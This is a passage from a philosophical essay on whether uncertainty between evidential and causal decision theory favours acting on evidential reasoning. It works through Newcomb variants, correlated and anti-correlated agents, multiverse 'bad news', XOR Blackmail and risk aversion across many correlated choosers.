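MacAskill and colleagues offer a pair of cases against this. In both, the predictor is 99 percent reliable and puts a million dollars in box B if she predicts that the chooser will take only B. In the first case, box A holds 980,000 dollars. On EDT each option is worth 990,000 dollars, while on CDT taking both boxes is better by 980,000 dollars. Even somebody who is 90 percent confident in EDT might as well take both. In the second case, box A is empty. On CDT the options are equally good, because adding an empty box changes nothing,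 while on EDT taking only B is better by 980,000 dollars. Even somebody who is 90 percent confident in CDT might as well take only B.

Both answers seem right. But EDT gives no reason to take both boxes when A holds 980,000 dollars, and CDT gives no reason to leave the empty box. So a person who goes only by the correct theory, whichever it is, can't explain both answers.

These cases don't show enough to support the wager, because in each of them uncertainty only breaks a tie. The doctor could follow her favourite theory whenever it ranks one option above the others, and use her second favourite only to break ties. She would then get both cases right without ever letting a theory in which she has 1 percent credence overrule one in which she has 99 percent.

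EDT and CDT conflict in another pair of cases, from MacAskill's earlier work. In the first, the opaque box may hold a million doses of the cure, and the transparent box holds a stick of gum. Most people feel that she should leave the gum. In the second, the transparent box also holds a million doses, and the opaque box may hold a million doses and a stick of gum. Leaving the transparent box now means giving up a million doses she can see, and people feel that she should take both. If the predictor is practically infallible, EDT favours one box and CDT favours two in both cases, so neither theory alone fits both reactions, but hedging between them does. (If the predictor were only 99 percent reliable, EDT would also recommend taking both boxes in the second case, and the theories would agree there.) MacAskill and colleagues also report a study, run by them and others, in which people were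 more likely to take one box when the stakes were higher for EDT than for CDT.

Doubts about decision theory may not explain these reactions. A convinced causal theorist might still see a one-in-a-billion chance that her choice somehow affects what is in the opaque box. That chance of saving a million people is worth a thousandth of a life, which is more than gum is worth. When the transparent box holds a million doses, the same chance is far too small to change her choice. So even with no credence in EDT, she would give the same pair of answers as someone who hedges.

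Robert Nozick had already noticed in 1993 that intuitions about Newcomb's problem depend on the stakes. He thought that EDT and CDT both have force, and that the weights in his sum of their expected utilities measure that force rather than anyone's confidence in either theory. *Meta Decision Theory and Newcomb's Problem* points out that this makes his proposal a decision theory on the same level as EDT and CDT. It therefore escapes a regress that threatens MacAskill's proposal.

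The best argument for hedging involves a book, brought by time machine from the year 10,000, that sets out the correct decision theory so clearly that any reader would be convinced, with Moral Newcomb as a worked example. The doctor can read it for five dollars, and she will forget its contents once she has chosen. EDT recommends taking one box and CDT recommends taking both, but on either theory, buying the book and then making the recommended choice is five dollars worse than just making that choice. So if she should do what the correct theory recommends, she shouldn't buy the book, whichever theory that is. Yet with ten lives at stake on one theory and one on the other, not buying it seems reckless. Breaking ties doesn't help here, because her favourite theory isn't indifferent and recommends keeping the money.

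The book still shows only that her uncertainty matters, not that she should weigh it by the stakes. MacAskill and colleagues concede this, but they think that anyone who accepts that such uncertainty matters should plausibly accept hedging too.

They also acknowledge a regress. A rule for hedging between decision theories is itself a second-order decision theory, and people can reasonably be unsure about that too. One rival is My Favourite Theory, the rule of following whichever first-order theory one finds most credible and ignoring the others. They don't think anyone should give this rule zero credence. The doctor then needs a third-order theory to choose between it and hedging, and so on without end.

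Suppose a million people are correlated with the doctor at one percentage point, so that the stakes on EDT are about 88,000 lives. Her credence in EDT is 1 percent as before, and she is also 99 percent confident in My Favourite Theory and 1 percent confident in hedging. My Favourite Theory favours two boxes by one life, while hedging favours one box by about 879. If she hedges between these two rules, counting lives the same way for both, one box wins by 8.79 to 0.99. The wager therefore wins again at the next level if she hedges there, but someone who follows her favourite theory at every level takes two boxes.

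She could end the regress by holding that some second-order rule binds people whether or not they believe it. A causal theorist will then ask why CDT can't bind people the same way, which would make second-order rules unnecessary. MacAskill and colleagues assume for the purposes of their paper that the regress has a solution, but they don't claim to have found it.

It is also unclear what kind of "ought" applies when someone hedges between decision theories. People who hedge between moral theories often say that the correct theory determines what one morally ought to do, and that hedging determines what it is rational to do given one's doubts. That distinction seems unavailable here, because decision theories are already about what is rational. A more basic worry is that there may be no fact about which decision theory is correct. If the correct theory is the one that best serves a person's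 goals, each theory is correct by its own standard, because each uses its own probabilities to measure success. If choosing between them is more like a matter of taste, it's hard to see what someone with a 1 percent credence in EDT would be 1 percent confident of.

MacAskill and colleagues call it an open question whether people should hedge, for reasons such as the regress and the unclear "ought". They defend only the claim that if people should hedge, they should generally follow EDT.

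Johan Gustafsson defended My Favourite Theory with Olle Torpman in 2014 but has since turned against it. In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, he argues that it can lead someone through a series of choices that is worse than the opposite series according to every moral theory in which they have any credence. His argument is about moral theories, and somebody would have to rework it for decision theories. If it works there too, My Favourite Theory, the main rival to hedging, is much less attractive than it was when MacAskill and colleagues wrote.

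### One scale for both theories

The doctor can say that more is at stake on EDT than on CDT only by measuring both on the same scale. Such comparisons are notoriously difficult between moral theories. Suppose someone can stop a runaway trolley from killing five people only by pushing a man into its path. A consequentialist theory favours pushing him, for a net saving of four lives, and a theory of duties may forbid it, but neither theory specifies how many lives the prohibition is worth.

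MacAskill and colleagues think that the problem nearly disappears for decision theories, because neither EDT nor CDT specifies what to value. The doctor should therefore use the same value function in both sums. This is obvious if an ethical theory supplies her values, as when she just wants to save as many lives as possible.

Some philosophers instead construct a person's value function from her preferences, which makes it harder to show that EDT and CDT can share a scale of value. James Joyce proved a general theorem in 1999 that starts from what a person prefers, and what she finds more likely, on the supposition that something is true. EDT and CDT handle suppositions differently, but they agree when the supposition is a tautology, a statement that is true no matter what, and that agreement alone is enough to fix one scale for both.

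The wager works only if the doctor's values are altruistic. If the boxes held money for her to spend on herself, she would have no reason to care how much her duplicates received, so the number of duplicates wouldn't raise her stakes on either theory.

A sceptic could object that this choice of scale unfairly favours EDT. In a well-known case from ethics, the total and average views are scaled to agree about a one-person world. Far more is then at stake on the total view in any large world, so anyone who hedges between the two will nearly always follow the total view. Several philosophers take this as a reason not to compare the views that way. The proposal for EDT and CDT looks similar, because it makes the theories agree about a world without correlations and then adds billions of correlated people.

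The reply is that correlations can also lower the stakes on EDT, whereas extra people never make the average view the one with more at stake. MacAskill and colleagues illustrate this with the Evil Twin case. Box A holds 10,000 dollars for an effective charity, and box B holds 20,000 dollars for it if a 99 percent reliable predictor foresaw that the chooser would take only B. On CDT, taking both boxes is better by 10,000 dollars. On EDT, taking only B is better by 19,800 − 10,200 = 9,600 dollars. But the chooser has an evil twin who faces the same problem with half the money and is certain to choose as she does. He gives his winnings to an anti-charity, where each dollar undoes the good of a dollar given to the charity. If she takes only B, he does too, which undoes half the gain. The stakes on EDT fall to 4,800 dollars, while those on CDT are still 10,000.

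With two twins of this kind, the stakes on EDT are zero. With three, EDT favours taking both boxes by 4,800 dollars, and with five by 14,400, which is more than the stakes on CDT. A single good twin playing for half the money would also bring the stakes on EDT to 14,400 dollars, but in favour of taking one box.

The Evil Twin case shows that sharing a value function doesn't guarantee that EDT wins. It won't satisfy someone who complains that EDT wins nearly every time in practice, since MacAskill and colleagues themselves describe such cases as "few and far between". They argue that with very many correlated people, it would be a remarkable coincidence if the effects nearly cancelled out.

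A better defence is that total and average utilitarians disagree about how good an outcome is, but evidential and causal theorists can agree that saving a thousand lives is a thousand times as good as saving one. To make the stakes on EDT smaller, the sceptic would have to say that a life counts for less in EDT's calculation of expected value than in CDT's, and it is hard to see why it should. The causal theorist objects instead that evidence of lives saved elsewhere gives the doctor no reason to act. That is an objection to EDT rather than to measuring both theories' stakes on the same scale, and the doctor's 99 percent credence in CDT already reflects it.

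She could also avoid comparing lives by rescaling each theory's values so that both theories carry equal weight. In Moral Newcomb, her credences would then determine her choice, and she would take both boxes however many people were correlated with her. Gustafsson argues that his objection to My Favourite Theory also applies to methods of this type, again as ways of dealing with moral uncertainty.

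### Good twins, evil twins and people who do the opposite

If the doctor grants all of this, what she should do depends on who the others are. They can undermine the wager if they share her values but are anti-correlated with her, or if they are correlated with her but have opposite values, like the evil twin. The evidential sum depends only on the combination of correlation and values. An evil twin who tends to do the reverse of what she does adds to the sum, since her saving lives is evidence that he is failing to do harm.

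MacAskill and colleagues argue by induction that unless the doctor has some reason to think she is special, she should expect more people to be correlated with her than anti-correlated. In Wilkinson's fuller version, the doctor knows at least one agent, herself, with her preferences and ways of reasoning, and presumably knows many others who are fairly similar. These others often choose differently from her, but her choosing something isn't evidence that they won't. If most of the agents she hasn't met were anti-correlated with her, she would be in a surprisingly special position, and she has no reason to think she is.

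This is persuasive about anti-correlation. One of two thermometers in the same room would need a peculiar fault to fall whenever the other rose. Evolution also tends to remove creatures that reliably do the opposite of what sound reasoning recommends. But the people the doctor knows grew up on the same planet as her, many in the same culture, so they aren't a random sample of everyone who will ever live, let alone of those who live elsewhere.

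Wilkinson shows that, with enough agents, an anti-correlated minority does not change the verdict. A majority would reverse it. Suppose a million other people face Moral Newcomb, 600,000 anti-correlated with the doctor and 400,000 correlated, each by one percentage point. Then $K$ is −2,000, and EDT favours taking both boxes by about 17,600 lives. MacAskill and colleagues accept this. Even someone virtually certain of EDT should take both boxes in such a world, and the stakes on EDT are still enormous. CDT also recommends taking both boxes, so there is no conflict between the theories to hedge against.

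The painkiller case turns out worse. With the same million doctors, a doctor who gives the drug relieves one hour of pain, but her choice is evidence that about 2,000 fewer hours are relieved elsewhere. Under CDT she should give the drug, and under EDT she should withhold it. Even at 1 percent credence in EDT, hedging favours leaving the patient in pain by about 20 to 1. An altruist who accepts the wager therefore needs a good reason to believe that most of the agents whose choices correlate with hers are on her side.

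MacAskill and colleagues also offer an argument for readers who doubt the induction. They say it would be a striking coincidence if correlated and anti-correlated people were evenly balanced. If there aren't more correlated people, there must be many more anti-correlated people, and the stakes on EDT are large either way.

This doesn't work for a doctor who has no idea which group is larger, even if she is certain that they are unequal, because the stakes on EDT depend on her probabilities, not on the true numbers. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that 600,000 of the million are correlated and 400,000 anti-correlated, or the reverse. One possibility gives a $K$ of 2,000 and the other a $K$ of −2,000, so her expected $K$ is zero and the stakes are 8.8 lives, just as if she were alone.

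Uncertainty about values may be harder to remove than uncertainty about reasoning. Selection favours agents who reason well, but a good reasoner could have almost any goals, so most of those who reason like her may not share her concern for other people's lives. If she thinks good twins and evil twins are equally common, the evidence from them balances out, and she again follows the theory she finds more credible.

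The evil twins reason as she does, so if she investigates which group is in the majority, they will too. This weakens the argument that EDT gives her a strong reason to investigate because a huge number of lives would depend on her choice if the good twins proved to be the majority. If 60 percent of the twins share her values, she will discover that she is in the majority, and the evil twins will discover that they are in the minority. They will then have different evidence from hers, so her choice will no longer be a good guide to theirs. Each group will be correlated mainly with itself, and each will have reason to take one box given its own values.

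This apparent case for one-boxing assumes that even a slight difference in evidence would completely break the correlation between her choice and those of her evil twins. If both groups would have taken one box whatever their research showed, they still share that disposition, and her choice may still be evidence about what the evil twins do.

A simpler reply is to deny that the odds are even, and they need to favor the helpful group only slightly. In the example with a million people, where the doctor's credence in EDT is 1 percent, she should take one box if she is more than about 50.3 percent confident that the larger group is the helpful one. She has some grounds for this. She is herself a definite example of someone who reasons as she does and wants to save lives, and she may know of no definite example of her opposite. Distant evolved creatures might well disagree with her about whether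 a room looks better in red or green, but most probably regard suffering as worse than happiness. Strange values are also usually not opposite values. A creature that cares only about collecting shells has no interest in saving lives or in preventing anyone from being saved, so it adds roughly nothing to the sum unless its choices do harm by accident.

People's values may also affect how similarly they reason. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, sketches a model of decision-making on which agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't. He is criticizing a different proposal, that people should compromise with distant agents who have other values. But the same claim would help the wager, because it would make the doctor's choice evidence mostly about her good twins and hardly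 at all about her evil ones.

A sceptic can still refuse to name a single probability. If the doctor says only that her confidence in a helpful majority is between 40 and 60 percent, the evidential calculation ranges from favouring taking both boxes by about 3,500 lives to favouring taking one by about 3,500, and the wager doesn't determine which she should do. To settle it, she has to believe that her reasons for optimism about people she'll never meet are strong enough to raise the bottom of that range above 50 percent.

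## The objection that evidential decision theory rewards good news about how much exists

In the wager of MacAskill and colleagues, the doctor's choice is evidence about what other people choose, but the number of those people is assumed to be fixed. EDT doesn't require that assumption. If her choice were also evidence that reality contains many universes instead of one, EDT would count that too. Someone who wants less suffering might then have to regard an ordinary act of kindness as terrible news, because more universes could contain more suffering.

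### A kindness that counts as bad news

Suppose reality is either a single universe, $S$, or a multiverse, $M$. Let $V_S$ and $V_M$ be the value of everything in each, apart from the effects of the doctor's act. She can do $A$ or $B$, and doing $A$ makes her own surroundings better by an amount $d$, however many universes there are. Then

$$\mathrm{EEV}(A)=P(M\mid A)\,V_M+[1-P(M\mid A)]\,V_S+d.$$

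The expression for $B$ is the same, with $P(M\mid B)$ in place of $P(M\mid A)$ and without the $d$. Subtracting one from the other gives

$$\mathrm{EEV}(A)-\mathrm{EEV}(B)=d+\big[P(M\mid A)-P(M\mid B)\big]\,(V_M-V_S).$$

The first term is the local difference, which is all she causes. The second is the shift in her probability of a multiverse, multiplied by the difference in value between many universes and one. Distant suffering cancelled out of her earlier calculations only because she assumed that her act gave her no evidence about how much of it there was. On CDT it always cancels, since she has no influence on the number of universes.

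An invented example shows how lopsided the two terms can be. Say that each universe holds $10^{10}$ units of suffering and that the multiverse has a million universes, so it holds $10^{16}$ units. A kind act prevents 100 units but, for some reason, also raises the probability of the multiverse by 0.0001. For someone who counts only suffering, the kind act comes out ahead by

$$100-0.0001\times(10^{16}-10^{10})\approx-10^{12}.$$

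Expected suffering rises by about a trillion units, so EDT forbids the kind act, even though the act creates no suffering. A shift far smaller than one in ten thousand would give the same result. The two terms balance when the shift is 100 divided by $10^{16}-10^{10}$, or about $10^{-14}$, and any larger shift is enough for EDT to forbid the act.

Correlated doctors help only a little. If the doctor thinks the multiverse is as likely as not, and each of its universes contains one perfect duplicate of her, then her kindness is evidence that about 50 million units are prevented. A shift of only about five in a billion would still outweigh this. Doubting EDT doesn't help much either. With 1 percent credence in EDT, the loss under the wager's hedging rule is $10^{10}$ units and the gain is 99, so somebody who is almost sure of CDT should withhold the kindness too.

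The verdict depends on what she values. On the total view, if each universe contains $10^{10}$ more units of happiness than of suffering, the same shift makes the kind act better by about $10^{12}$. But an optimist of this sort should also commit a cruelty that does 100 units of harm if the cruelty, rather than the kindness, raises the probability of a multiverse. On the average view, a million universes just like this one are no better or worse than one, so a higher probability of a multiverse is in itself neither good nor bad news. The doctor's kindness raises the average by less in a multiverse, but it still raises it, so the average view favours kindness whatever the shift. The problem returns, though, if universes elsewhere are worse on average than this one.

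### Where a shift could come from

An act is evidence for a multiverse only if the doctor considers the act more probable in a multiverse than in a single universe. Suppose she gives the two hypotheses even odds and hasn't yet decided what to do. For a shift of 0.0001, she must put her chance of acting kindly at 50.005 percent if there are many universes and 49.995 percent if there is one. She has no obvious reason to do so, because as far as anybody knows, whether inflation went on forever has no bearing on whether a tired doctor walks back to a ward.

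A critic could answer that the doctor can't be sure of this to fourteen decimal places. She can't, but the shift is a difference between her own probabilities, so if she suspects a hidden connection and has no idea which way it runs, her expected shift is zero. She needs some reason to associate kindness with many universes in particular. The objection is stronger if the doctor refuses to name exact probabilities. If she says only that the shift lies between $-10^{-13}$ and $10^{-13}$, EDT doesn't determine whether she should give the painkiller.

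The doctor could also shift enormously toward believing in a multiverse by mistake, if she goes back and describes her evidence as "a doctor in this situation went back." Suppose each universe contains one doctor in exactly this situation, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of going back. The probability that at least one goes back is 0.001 if there is one universe and practically 1 if there are a million. Her description of the evidence would therefore turn even odds on a multiverse into 99.9 percent. By the same reasoning, every unusual act of kindness would be strong evidence that many universes exist.

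In *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe*, Bostrom (2001) finds the same problem in cosmology. In a big enough world somebody makes every possible observation, so the fact that someone made a given observation can't count against any theory of such a world. Cosmologists still test these theories, and he argues that they can because they have more specific evidence, that they themselves made the observation. Under SSA, they then ask what fraction of observers would make it. The doctor should likewise ask what fraction of doctors in her situation go back. The answer is one in a thousand on both hypotheses, so the shift disappears.

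What about an astronomer who dreads the discovery of a multiverse? It may seem that EDT would have her leave the telescope alone. But deciding to look isn't bad news in expectation. Suppose she starts at 50 percent and has a test that gives the right answer 90 percent of the time, whichever is true. Half the time the result will take her to 90 percent and half the time to 10 percent, for an average of 50. In general, if $E$ is one possible result,

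$$P(M)=P(E)\,P(M\mid E)+P(\text{not }E)\,P(M\mid\text{not }E),$$

so the possible good news and bad news balance exactly. Her decision to look would be bad news only if people were more inclined to look in a multiverse.

The same identity implies that if a doctor's kindness really is bad news, her unkindness must be good news, and this has an awkward consequence. Suppose someone offers to tell her for free how many universes there are. She knows that she would be kind after hearing either answer, because only the 100 units would then be at stake. But if accepting the offer is not itself evidence about the number of universes, it leaves the probability of a multiverse at 50 percent, while refusing the offer and leaving the patient in pain lowers it to 49.995 percent. EDT therefore ranks refusing and leaving the patient in pain higher by about $5\times10^{11}$ units.

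### A deer at the cave and a burst in the sky

The connection between an act and how much exists is easier to understand when the act helps determine how many people there will be. Bostrom's *Paradoxes of the Self-Sampling Assumption* describes an Adam and Eve who are the only people so far and know that if they have a child, they will have billions of descendants. Adam is tired of hunting, so he and Eve resolve to have a child unless a wounded deer limps past their cave that morning. On an ordinary morning, the chance of such a deer passing is one in ten thousand.

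On SSA, Adam should now be almost certain that the deer will come. If it does, only two people will ever have existed, and he was bound to be one of the first two. If it doesn't, he is one of the first two among more than two billion people, which has a probability below one in a billion. The odds on the deer are therefore at least 0.0001 to 0.000000001, or 100,000 to 1. Bostrom notes that Adam can repeat the trick, though to do so ten mornings in a row he would have to intend about $10^{40}$ offspring.

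Bostrom denies that Adam can summon deer by willpower, though it looks as if he can. Adam's intention indicates a deer without causing one, as a falling barometer indicates rain. Bostrom also distinguishes the probability Adam should assign to a deer if he forms the intention, which is high, from what would have happened if he had formed it. Almost certainly no deer would have come, which we can tell because billions of people were born after him. Adam doesn't know that, so he would reach a false conclusion despite reasoning correctly from his evidence.

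People might conceivably arrange the second case. In the year 2100, an all-powerful and extremely stable world government, UN++, learns of a series of threatening gamma-ray bursts, each with a 90 percent chance of happening. It resolves that for every burst that occurs, it will found enough space colonies to multiply the number of humans who ever live by some factor $m$. For a single burst with $m = 1{,}000$, the odds that it occurs fall on SSA from 9:1 to 9:1,000, so its probability drops from 90 percent to about 0.9 percent.

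Bostrom writes that non-causal decision theories would recommend the plan if the bursts are bad enough. Causal theorists would normally call it misguided, since a population policy can't stop a burst. They could disagree only if they held a theory of causation on which a long enough run of coincidences between the plan and the bursts would count as causal influence. In that case, UN++ should adopt the plan if it expects to adopt it and drop it if it expects to drop it, which Bostrom calls a somewhat degenerate decision problem.

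On EDT, the plan appeals to someone who mainly wants less suffering because it is evidence both that the bursts won't come and that the human population will stay small. But she is committing the government to creating vast numbers of people if the reasoning misleads her, and some of their lives would be miserable.

EDT may not be the only source of the problem, because the strange probabilities come from SSA. Bostrom also blames SSA, at least the version in which people reason as if they were drawn from all observers who ever live, and he proposes a more flexible choice of reference class. He adds that anyone who accepts SSA should think it astronomically unlikely that UN++ will ever carry out such a plan. If it did, either the bursts would mysteriously fail, or we would turn out to be among the very first of an astronomical number of humans. UN++ would also have to be sure that it would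 never change course and that no aliens lived in remote parts of the universe. Milan Ćirković thought that doubts about these conditions might make the cases less troubling. Bostrom suspects that realistic numbers would make the shifts in probability smaller without removing them.

The proviso about aliens matters a lot in a large world. Suppose $10^{20}$ other observers exist whatever Adam does, and that they belong to the class he reasons about. Two billion descendants would then change the total by two parts in a hundred billion, and the chance of a deer would stay at about one in ten thousand. If the others include countless Adams who form the same intention, one in ten thousand of them will see a deer, and he has no reason to think he is one of those who will. So the more firmly someone believes in a large world, the less of a problem Lazy Adam is for her.

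### What she already knows about her motives

Ellery Eells offered a more general way to protect EDT, known as the tickle defence. As Isaacs and Levinstein summarize it, the predictor's forecast in Newcomb's problem and the chooser's act both come from her beliefs and desires, and she can feel the pull of these (the "tickle") before she acts. Once she has taken that feeling into account, her act gives her no further evidence about the forecast, so she has no evidential reason to leave the second box.

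Suppose that kind people really were more common in a multiverse, because whatever makes universes numerous also makes their inhabitants soft-hearted. The doctor feels pity for her patient. That is bad news, and it raises her probability of a multiverse by 0.0001. But she has the bad news already, and

$$P(M\mid A,\text{ pity})=P(M\mid B,\text{ pity}).$$

Ignoring the patient wouldn't make her any less soft-hearted. The shift between the two acts is zero, so EDT recommends the painkiller for its 100 units of relief.

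This seems right about kindness, but it brings back the worry that a doctor who knows her own motives learns nothing about the million others from her choice. An evidentialist who likes the wager therefore needs the doctor's choice to remain evidence about other doctors after it stops being evidence about the number of universes.

The difference may lie in Wilkinson's reply to that worry, which is that she learns how she responds to her desires by choosing. If the number of universes affects her choice at all, it presumably does so through her character and circumstances, which she can observe beforehand. This is an argument about how minds probably work, and its strength depends on how accurate her introspection is.

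EDT also has trouble with agents who can predict their own choices very well. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, imagine an agent that is almost certain to choose badly and would choose well only if cosmic rays struck it. Choosing well would mean that it had been hit, in which case it would pay a considerable sum to be reset, so EDT may rank the better act below the worse one. Similarly, if a doctor who knows herself thoroughly is nearly certain that she will give the painkiller, she withholds it only in unusual worlds, such as those where she has had a stroke or badly misread her situation. Her probability of a multiverse conditional on withholding it could easily differ from her ordinary probability by more than $10^{-14}$. If she is completely certain that she will give it, that conditional probability is undefined.

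Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, reports that critics regard both the tickle defence and ratification as failures. Ratification requires that an act still look best when one supposes one has chosen it. Khan builds on a newer attempt by Simon Huttegger, whose theory of deliberation makes the recommendations of evidential and causal theorists agree. If that succeeds in general, the conflict that drives the wager also disappears.

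### Paying for good news

Soares and Fallenstein devised a case, now usually called XOR Blackmail, that they think the tickle defence can't handle. An artificial agent trades on the stock market. There is a 0.4 percent chance of a scandal at a company it has invested in, and the scandal would cost the agent 150 million dollars. An honest researcher knows whether there is a scandal. She has also read the agent's source code and can predict its behaviour perfectly. If either there is a scandal or the agent will pay on receiving her message, but not both, she sends the message, which asks for 100 million dollars. The message explains all this but doesn't disclose which of the two is true.

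| | No scandal (99.6 percent) | Scandal (0.4 percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that pays when asked | Message comes; loses 100 million | No message; loses 150 million |
| Agent that refuses when asked | No message; loses nothing | Message comes; loses 150 million |

When the message arrives, the agent's evidence leaves only two possibilities. If it pays, there is no scandal and it loses 100 million. If it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses 150 million. Under EDT, the agent should therefore pay. Under CDT, it should refuse, because paying has no effect on whether there is a scandal. Noticing an inclination to pay beforehand doesn't change what EDT recommends. The researcher's forecast always matches what the agent finally does, so the act is still evidence about the scandal.

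The disposition to pay costs an average of 0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150 = 100.2 million dollars, while the disposition to refuse costs 0.6 million. Agents that pay suffer the scandal just as often as agents that refuse, and their willingness to pay also brings them the message almost every time there is no scandal.

The case can be adapted to the size of reality, and it then supplies the shift that ordinary kindness lacks. Suppose an honest oracle knows how many universes there are and can predict the doctor perfectly. The oracle writes to her only if exactly one of two things is true: there is a multiverse, or she will leave her patient in pain after reading the letter. On EDT she should leave him in pain, because doing so shows that there is only one universe. With the invented numbers, she should by the same reasoning be willing to cause nearly $10^{16}$ units of suffering for this news.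 If she is disposed to comply, her patients will suffer for nothing whenever there is only one universe.

An evidentialist can reply that an agent who already has the message is choosing whether to pay, not which disposition to have. Among agents in that position, those who pay lose 100 million dollars and those who refuse lose 150 million. Refusers do better overall because they seldom get the message, but that doesn't help an agent who has already received it. Before any message came, EDT would have favoured a binding promise to refuse, since that costs 0.6 million dollars rather than 100.2 million. A critic would see this as a further problem for EDT. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) argues, in discussing other cases, that if it is rational to bind oneself in advance, it is also rational to act as though one had.

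The dispute soon becomes circular. Frank Arntzenius described a bettor who follows EDT and tends to lose money over the long run because a predictor has foreseen which bets will win. Arif Ahmed, the leading defender of EDT, answered that such a bettor isn't expected to do worse, given what is known when each bet is placed. Wolfgang Schwarz objects that Ahmed is judging decision rules by their expected payoff conditional on the act, which is EDT's own standard. The critic of paying has a similar problem, because averaging over all the agents who might have received a message assumes that dispositions are what matter.

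### Whether EDT hides from the facts

When David Lewis accused EDT of managing the news, he added that it "commends the ostrich as rational". Taken literally, this is unfair. Ahmed defines an ostrich more narrowly, as someone who manipulates their own beliefs directly, for instance by taking a pill that makes everything seem fine. EDT doesn't recommend the pill, because taking it isn't evidence that everything is fine.

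The idea behind EDT also seems reasonable, as even Isaacs and Levinstein grant. Someone who wants to know how well things will go if she does $A$ should look only at worlds where she does $A$.

An altruist who follows this advice can end up hurting people. Elga (2020) gives an example in *Newcomb University*. Professor Evidentia wants her visitor, Ms. Neutra, to receive as few electric shocks as possible. Last week a very reliable device predicted whether Evidentia would shock Neutra today. If it predicted a shock, it did nothing; otherwise, it gave Neutra twenty shocks. Shocking Neutra now is therefore evidence that she gets one shock in total, while refraining is evidence that she gets twenty, so Evidentia reaches for the stun gun. When Neutra tries to tell her what happened last week, Evidentia puts her fingers in her ears, because either answer would show her that another shock was pointless.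 She would then refrain, and the device would probably have predicted that and given Neutra the twenty shocks.

Evidentia's choice has the same structure as the doctor's refusal to be kind, and it looks monstrous. But Elga compares her with a causalist colleague, Professor Causey, who keeps sticking his finger into electrical outlets. The outlets shock anyone who was predicted to touch them, and the shock is slightly worse if that person holds back. Causey gets a shock every time, while people who walk past never do. Elga thinks the two professors' situations differ only superficially, so hardly any standard theory implies that both are choosing wrongly.

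His explanation is that readers don't fully believe the story. They suspect that the outlet is ordinary and the device is an ordinary smoke detector, and if the professors took that suspicion seriously enough, stopping would be the right choice under both theories. This is a good defence of EDT in the invented example about universes. Most people who find its verdict absurd probably reject the premise that kindness is evidence of a multiverse, and they are right to reject it.

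The defence works less well against Isaacs and Levinstein's own case, which contains no predictor. Kidnappers toss a fair coin and will torture John if it lands tails. In each of two rounds he sees a red or green light. The light is green with 90 percent probability if the coin landed heads, and red with 90 percent probability if it landed tails. When he sees red he can pay a dollar, which guarantees that any later light will also be red. His captors then erase his memory of the round. John is certain that he always makes the same choice when he sees red, and he sees red now.

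If he doesn't pay, his probability of torture is 90 percent. If he pays, he should suspect that he is in the second round and that he bought this red light in the first. In a version of the case with bright and dim lights, which avoids a dispute about how memory loss affects evidence, his probability then drops to about 86.7 percent, so EDT tells him to pay. But the coin has already landed, and people who pay are tortured exactly as often as people who don't. They see more red lights, so each one is weaker evidence of torture. The tickle defence doesn't help, because the probability depends on whether he actually pays. Isaacs and Levinstein concede that ratification would plausibly change the verdict, but they reject it because it sometimes forbids every available act.

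EDT doesn't favor less reliable signals in general. Isaacs and Levinstein imagine a company that warns its customers the day before a migraine and, for an extra fee, adds false warnings so that each warning is less alarming. Someone who follows EDT wouldn't pay the fee, since the risk of a migraine is the same either way. John pays because his choice now is evidence about his choice in the other round. Isaacs and Levinstein point out that a twin who is sure to choose as he does could replace his other self. The wager also depends on treating one's own choice as evidence about the choices of people who think alike, so its defenders can't easily dismiss John's case as too exotic.

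Cases like John's are a good reason to lower one's credence in EDT, but some critics go too far in concluding that it deserves none, which would block the wager. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) maintains that EDT and CDT both face counterexamples. In one by Soares and Fallenstein, a researcher will plant a destructive computer virus only if he is quite sure that his victim will pay to have it switched off. A victim who follows CDT pays once the virus is in place (as would one who follows EDT), so the researcher plants it. If one bad verdict justified zero credence in a theory, CDT would deserve none either. The wager can work even if one's credence in EDT is very low.

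Functional decision theory avoids the objection more cleanly. *Functional Decision Theory* distinguishes two calculators that do the same sum from two that both happen to be pink. If one calculator's answer to the sum had been different, the other's would have been too, but painting one green would leave the other pink. Doctors who reason alike are like the calculators doing the same sum. The scandal, John's coin and the number of universes don't depend on anybody's reasoning, so functional decision theory ignores what an act might indicate about them. *Functional Decision Theory* acknowledges that it has no satisfactory account of what would follow if a fixed procedure gave a different output. Even so, a doctor who reaches the wager through this theory can count the million other doctors without having to ask whether a painkiller is bad news about the size of the world.

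## Why caution about risk may disappear when one choice stands for many

The calculations in the wager and in the objections to it all multiplied the value of each outcome by its probability. A cautious altruist might refuse to do that. She might prefer to save one person for certain than to gamble on saving many, even if the gamble would save slightly more people on average, and few would call her irrational. Wilkinson argues that she can't be this cautious in a large world if she follows EDT and cares about distant people as much as nearby ones. She must then, in practice, maximise expected value, a policy known as risk neutrality.

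### A sure rescue or a spin of the wheel

Suppose the doctor can either save one person from drowning for certain or spin a roulette wheel with 37 pockets. If the ball lands on 0, she saves 38 people, and otherwise she saves nobody. Spinning saves 38/37, or about 1.027, people on average, so a risk-neutral doctor spins the wheel.

Two theories allow her to take the sure rescue. Expected utility theory assigns saving $v$ lives a utility $u(v)$, which may rise more and more slowly as $v$ grows. The curve also represents her attitude to risk, so this needn't mean that the 38th life matters less than the first. With $u(v)=\sqrt{v}$, the sure rescue has a utility of 1 and the wheel has an expected utility of $\sqrt{38}/37$, or about 0.17.

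Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory can leave the value of lives alone and adjust the probabilities instead. If the possible results run from the worst, $v_1$, to the best, $v_m$, a gamble is worth

$$\mathrm{REU}=v_1+\sum_{j=2}^{m}(v_j-v_{j-1})\,r\big(P(V\ge v_j)\big).$$

The doctor starts with the worst result and adds each possible improvement, weighted by $r(p)$, where $p$ is her probability of doing at least that well. If $r(p)=p$, this is ordinary expected value. If $r(p)=p^2$, the wheel is worth $38\times(1/37)^2$, or about 0.028 lives, so she again takes the sure rescue.

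Squaring the chance that a gamble reaches some level gives the chance that two independent runs both reach it. So a doctor with $r(p)=p^2$ values a gamble at the average result of the worse of two runs.

### Thousands of wheels

Now suppose that $n$ people, including the doctor, face this choice. The others are certain to choose as she does, but each spins a separate wheel. On EDT she is choosing between $n$ sure rescues and $n$ spins. By the law of large numbers, the average result of many independent trials approaches the expected value, so the total from the spins becomes more predictable relative to its size as $n$ grows.

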